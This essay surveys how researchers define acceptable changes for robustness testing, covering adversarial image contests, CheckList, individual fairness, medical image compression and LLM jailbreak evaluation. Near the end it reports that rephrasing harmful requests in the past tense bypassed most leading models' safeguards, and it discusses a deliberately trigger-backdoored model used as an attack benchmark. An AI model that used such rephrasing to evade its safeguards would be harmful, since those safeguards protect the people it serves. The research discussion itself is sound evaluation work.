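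*Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) describes a later contest that did use human judges on a large scale. About a hundred teams altered photographs to fool classifiers. Two early rounds used an automatic score that combined the attack's success rate, LPIPS and a measure of how natural the pictures looked as a group. In the final round, five people judged whether each picture that fooled the classifier had kept its meaning, and five rated its quality.

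| Team | Automatic score, round 1 | Automatic score, round 2 | Final score from judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvRandom | 82.0 | 74.9 | 2,210 |
| GoodAdv | 42.4 | 57.3 | 2,114 |
| DemiguiseWoo | 84.7 | 63.3 | 1,861 |
| Advers | 87.8 | 66.3 | 1,816 |
| fangzheng00 | 71.2 | 56.4 | 1,805 |

GoodAdv had by far the lowest score of these teams in the first round but came second in the final. It concentrated its changes in fine detail, which people see poorly. The final round also used new photographs, so the judges may not be the only reason for the difference.

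The winning team still relied on a distance. For each photograph, it tried L-infinity limits from 4 to 64 and kept the smallest at which the altered photograph fooled a separate group of networks. Contestants needed a rule that a program could apply, because they couldn't consult the judges at every step. With 5,000 photographs, five judges and two questions, scoring one team could take 50,000 answers. Adversarial training, which generates new pictures throughout, would need far more.

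### Listing the permitted kinds of change

It takes less work to write down particular transformations and test each one. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) does this with six attacks that developers are asked not to train on. Four were new: changes to JPEG encoding, fog, snow, and a striped noise pattern. A program adjusts each attack to disrupt the classifier as much as possible. The adjusted snowflakes were fainter than those in random snowfall and fooled classifiers more effectively.

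Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so the researchers compare each classifier with ones trained against the attack in question:

score = 100 × (sum of the classifier's accuracies at six strengths) / (sum of the best accuracies that such training achieved).

A score of 50 means the classifier is half as accurate under attack as classifiers prepared for that attack. The table shows some results on ImageNet-100.

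| Training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Score against L-infinity | Average score against the six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity up to 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity up to 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity up to 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2 up to 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Training against small L-infinity changes helped with the other attacks too. But raising the limit on those changes from 4 to 16 improved the L-infinity score by 17 points and lowered the average score on the six attacks by almost 5 points. A developer who looked only at the L-infinity score would have chosen the classifier that did worse against unexpected attacks.

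This approach still needs thresholds because every attack has its own strength setting. Kang and colleagues stopped increasing the strength when a trained classifier's accuracy fell below 25% or when the images began to confuse people. A later version, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), includes nineteen attacks outside the Lp family. A longer list covers more attacks, but a real attacker can still use one that isn't on it.

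CheckList, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), applies the same idea to language software. Its invariance tests require the answer to stay the same after a change, while its directional tests require it to move in a particular direction, or at least not in the opposite one. When a commercial program rated the sentiment of tweets about airlines, replacing one place name with another changed its answer in 20.8% of tests. Adding a negative remark, such as "You are lame", made the rating noticeably more positive in 34.6% of tests.

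The same edit can belong in both kinds of test. Suppose a program decides whether two questions are duplicates. Replacing a person's name in both questions should not change its answer, but replacing the name in only one should make the program treat them as different questions.

Someone has to think of each test, although a good procedure helps. In a user study, people who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

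### Asking people which cases deserve similar treatment

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues faced a related problem in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), which proposes that a decision system should treat similar people similarly. They express this condition, known as individual fairness, as

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

M(x) gives the probability of each outcome for person x, D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and d measures how different two people are for the task at hand. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart under d and the lender approves one with probability 0.7, it must approve the other with probability between 0.6 and 0.8.

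This is still a distance, but each task has its own, and it limits how much the output may change instead of requiring it to stay the same. The limit avoids the problem of a cat that gradually turns into a dog. If eleven applicants are in a row, each 0.1 from the next, and neighbors must get identical decisions, then all eleven get the same decision. If each applicant instead gets a probability of approval, that probability can rise from 0 for the first to 1 for the last. But chance then decides the cases in between, so two nearly identical applicants can receive different answers.

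Dwork and colleagues assume that the distance d is available, and acknowledge that justifying this assumption is one of the most challenging parts of their approach. They suggest that a regulator or civil rights organization might propose d and that the public should be able to debate it.

*An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (2019), by Christopher Jung and colleagues, describes a way to learn fairness requirements from people's judgments without asking them for numbers. People compare pairs of individuals and say, for example, that both deserve equal treatment or that one should be at least as likely as the other to get a loan. A program then finds the most accurate model that respects these answers. The researchers tried the method with human participants on records from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend.

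*Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing* (2022), by Florian Dorner and colleagues, examines software that detects toxic comments. A common rule is that swapping one group's name for another should not change the verdict, but "that's so gay" can be an insult while "that's so straight" is not. The researchers used language models to generate pairs of comments that differed in the group mentioned, and asked crowd workers whether a fair system should treat both comments alike. They then trained a model to predict the workers' answers and used it to choose pairs for training the toxicity detector.

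Predicting the answers saves much work, since even 1,000 comments form 499,500 pairs. But the predictor is itself a learned similarity measure, and a search could find pairs it gets wrong. It can also reproduce the prejudices of the people who supplied the answers, or hide their disagreements by predicting only the majority answer.

### Accepting changes that leave an outcome the same

Radiologists often care more about whether compression affects the diagnosis than about whether it is visible. In a 2011 position paper, the European Society of Radiology called compression that doesn't affect the diagnosis "diagnostically acceptable". The physicians in Flint's study applied a similar standard when they accepted visible damage, but they were giving an opinion about the pictures. A stricter test compares radiologists' accuracy when they diagnose from compressed and original scans. Koff and colleagues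 (2009) collected opinions and measured diagnostic accuracy in *Pan-Canadian Evaluation of Irreversible Compression Ratios*, a large study meant to support national guidelines. The Canadian Association of Radiologists recommends different limits for different kinds of scan and parts of the body.

Such tests need many cases. If compression changed the diagnosis in 1% of scans, a study of 300 scans would have about a 5% chance of finding no changed diagnoses. Radiologists sometimes disagree with their own earlier readings of the same scan, so researchers have to separate the effect of compression from this inconsistency. A compression limit that is safe for finding fractures may allow compression that erases the faint signs of another disease.

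Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Just Noticeable Difference Modeling for Deep Visual Features*, replace the radiologist with a neural network. They consider systems in which a camera or phone computes the features of an image and sends them elsewhere for analysis. If z is the list of features, h is the rest of the network and P measures how well it performs the task, they look for the largest change δ such that

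probability that [P(h(z)) − P(h(z + δ)) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − ρ.

Here ε is the largest acceptable drop in performance, and ρ is how often a larger drop may occur. Because this is hard to compute directly, a second network is trained to propose changes that are as large as possible while the first network's output stays nearly the same.

These changes did less harm to image classification and object detection than random noise of equal size. Performance stayed roughly stable for most models up to the predicted limit and fell noticeably beyond it. Using the predictions to decide which features to store less precisely also preserved performance better than assigning the same levels of precision at random.

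A tolerance of this kind is useful for saving bandwidth, but it can't test the same model's robustness, because every model passes if the allowed changes are those that don't change its output. Zhao and colleagues compare the output with the model's earlier output instead of the correct label, so the tolerance also counts preserving a mistake as acceptable. The tolerance depends on the model and the task, and they leave a more general version to future work.

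### How much a checkable test is worth

All four approaches are less convenient than a formula such as an L-infinity limit, which anyone can apply to any image. Researchers disagree about how much that convenience matters.

Nicholas Carlini's talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* presents the history of image robustness as a warning to alignment researchers. The field had a clear objective, which was to give an altered picture its original label. Researchers could also test a defense simply, with the same gradient descent that trains a network, by changing the picture instead of the network. Yet after more than 9,000 papers in ten years, Carlini saw very limited progress. One defense at a leading security conference seemed to have 100% accuracy under attack. Changing a single character, so that the attack searched in the opposite direction, reduced its accuracy to 5%.

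Alignment lacks even a clear objective. Carlini asks what mathematical function would equal 1 whenever a model gives instructions for building a bomb and 0 otherwise. Text may be easier to defend than images because it offers fewer possible inputs, but it is much harder to tell whether a text defense works. Carlini could test an image defense in two days and doubted that anyone knew how to do the same for a language model. Carlini advises choosing alignment problems that can be solved without first solving adversarial examples.

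This history is good evidence that a testable objective isn't enough for progress. It is weaker evidence that the underlying task is hopeless, because the objective was partly wrong. Bartoldson and colleagues found that some attacked images no longer clearly show what their original labels describe.

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that current tests combine too many questions. The score on a jailbreak test may depend on what counts as harmful, how good the attack is and which language model grades the replies, so a change in the score is hard to interpret. They propose studying these parts separately, for example by testing only whether an attack can make a model use slurs, which a program can detect.

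Their most useful proposal is a model trained to withhold a secret key unless the prompt contains a hidden trigger. Researchers would know in advance that a successful prompt exists, so if an attack failed, they would know the attack was at fault. With images, they can check an attack by removing all limits on how much it changes the picture, since an attacker who can replace the whole picture should always succeed. Attacks on language models often fail even without limits, and then nobody can tell whether the model is robust or the attack is weak.

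Schwinn and colleagues also give the main objection to their own position, which is that simple tests can create a false sense of security and that people have found important weaknesses by studying real systems directly. For instance, rewriting a harmful request in the past tense bypassed the safeguards of most leading models at the time.

Gilmer and colleagues are more worried about that objection. They connect adversarial examples with Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being useful once people optimize for it. They say more than fifty papers adopted much the same Lp rules without a realistic attacker in mind. In their MNIST test, a defense failed completely once they ignored its limit, which shows how little such results can carry over. They prefer work that starts from an observed attack. For example, one earlier team noticed that spammers misspelled suspicious words to get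 past filters, and built a filter that could handle the misspellings, though it didn't stop all spam.

This criticism would not apply to the hidden-trigger test if researchers used it only to compare attack methods. The test could not establish that an assistant is safe to release, because getting better at finding the trigger does not show which replies are harmful. The results from Kang and colleagues suggest that developers can optimize for a convenient test as long as they also check the result on several different attacks they did not train against.

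### Distances that nobody has written down

Alignment proposals sometimes depend on a distance without defining it. *Distance Functions are Hard*, a post by Grue_Slinky on a forum for alignment researchers, gives several examples. A plan for an AI that has little impact on the world may require a measure of how different two possible worlds are. Some theories of decision-making require a way to tell when two computer programs are similar enough that each should predict the other will act as it does.

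Grue_Slinky and a few others tried to define similarity between mathematical proofs. They counted two proofs as similar if a series of small edits could turn one into the other and every intermediate version was valid. But someone could make a small edit that adds an unrelated one-line proof to a long one, then delete the long proof piece by piece. The definition would count the two unrelated proofs as similar, for the same reason that a chain of unnoticed changes can add up to an obvious one.

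The post calls this kind of mistake a wrong-way reduction, which means replacing a hard problem with one at least as hard. If the right distance depends on which differences people care about, defining it requires much of the knowledge of human values that the proposal was supposed to capture.

One reader replied that the problem is writing distances by hand, since engineers have successfully trained networks to measure how similar two faces are. Grue_Slinky accepted that learned distances solve some practical problems and narrowed the claim to fully specified distances, which still seemed necessary for proving that a classifier has no adversarial examples. The reader answered that a perfectly accurate classifier would also be enough, which agrees with Tramèr and colleagues' proof that a perfect distance and a perfect classifier are equally hard to build.

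The reply is strongest where people can easily supply correct examples. Engineers can check whether two photographs show the same person, so they can collect millions of labeled pairs without deciding what similarity means in general. Nobody has comparable records of whether two possible futures differ in ways that matter. Learned distances also tend to fail under deliberate search, as LPIPS did, and an AI that chose its actions to keep a learned impact score low would be doing that kind of search.
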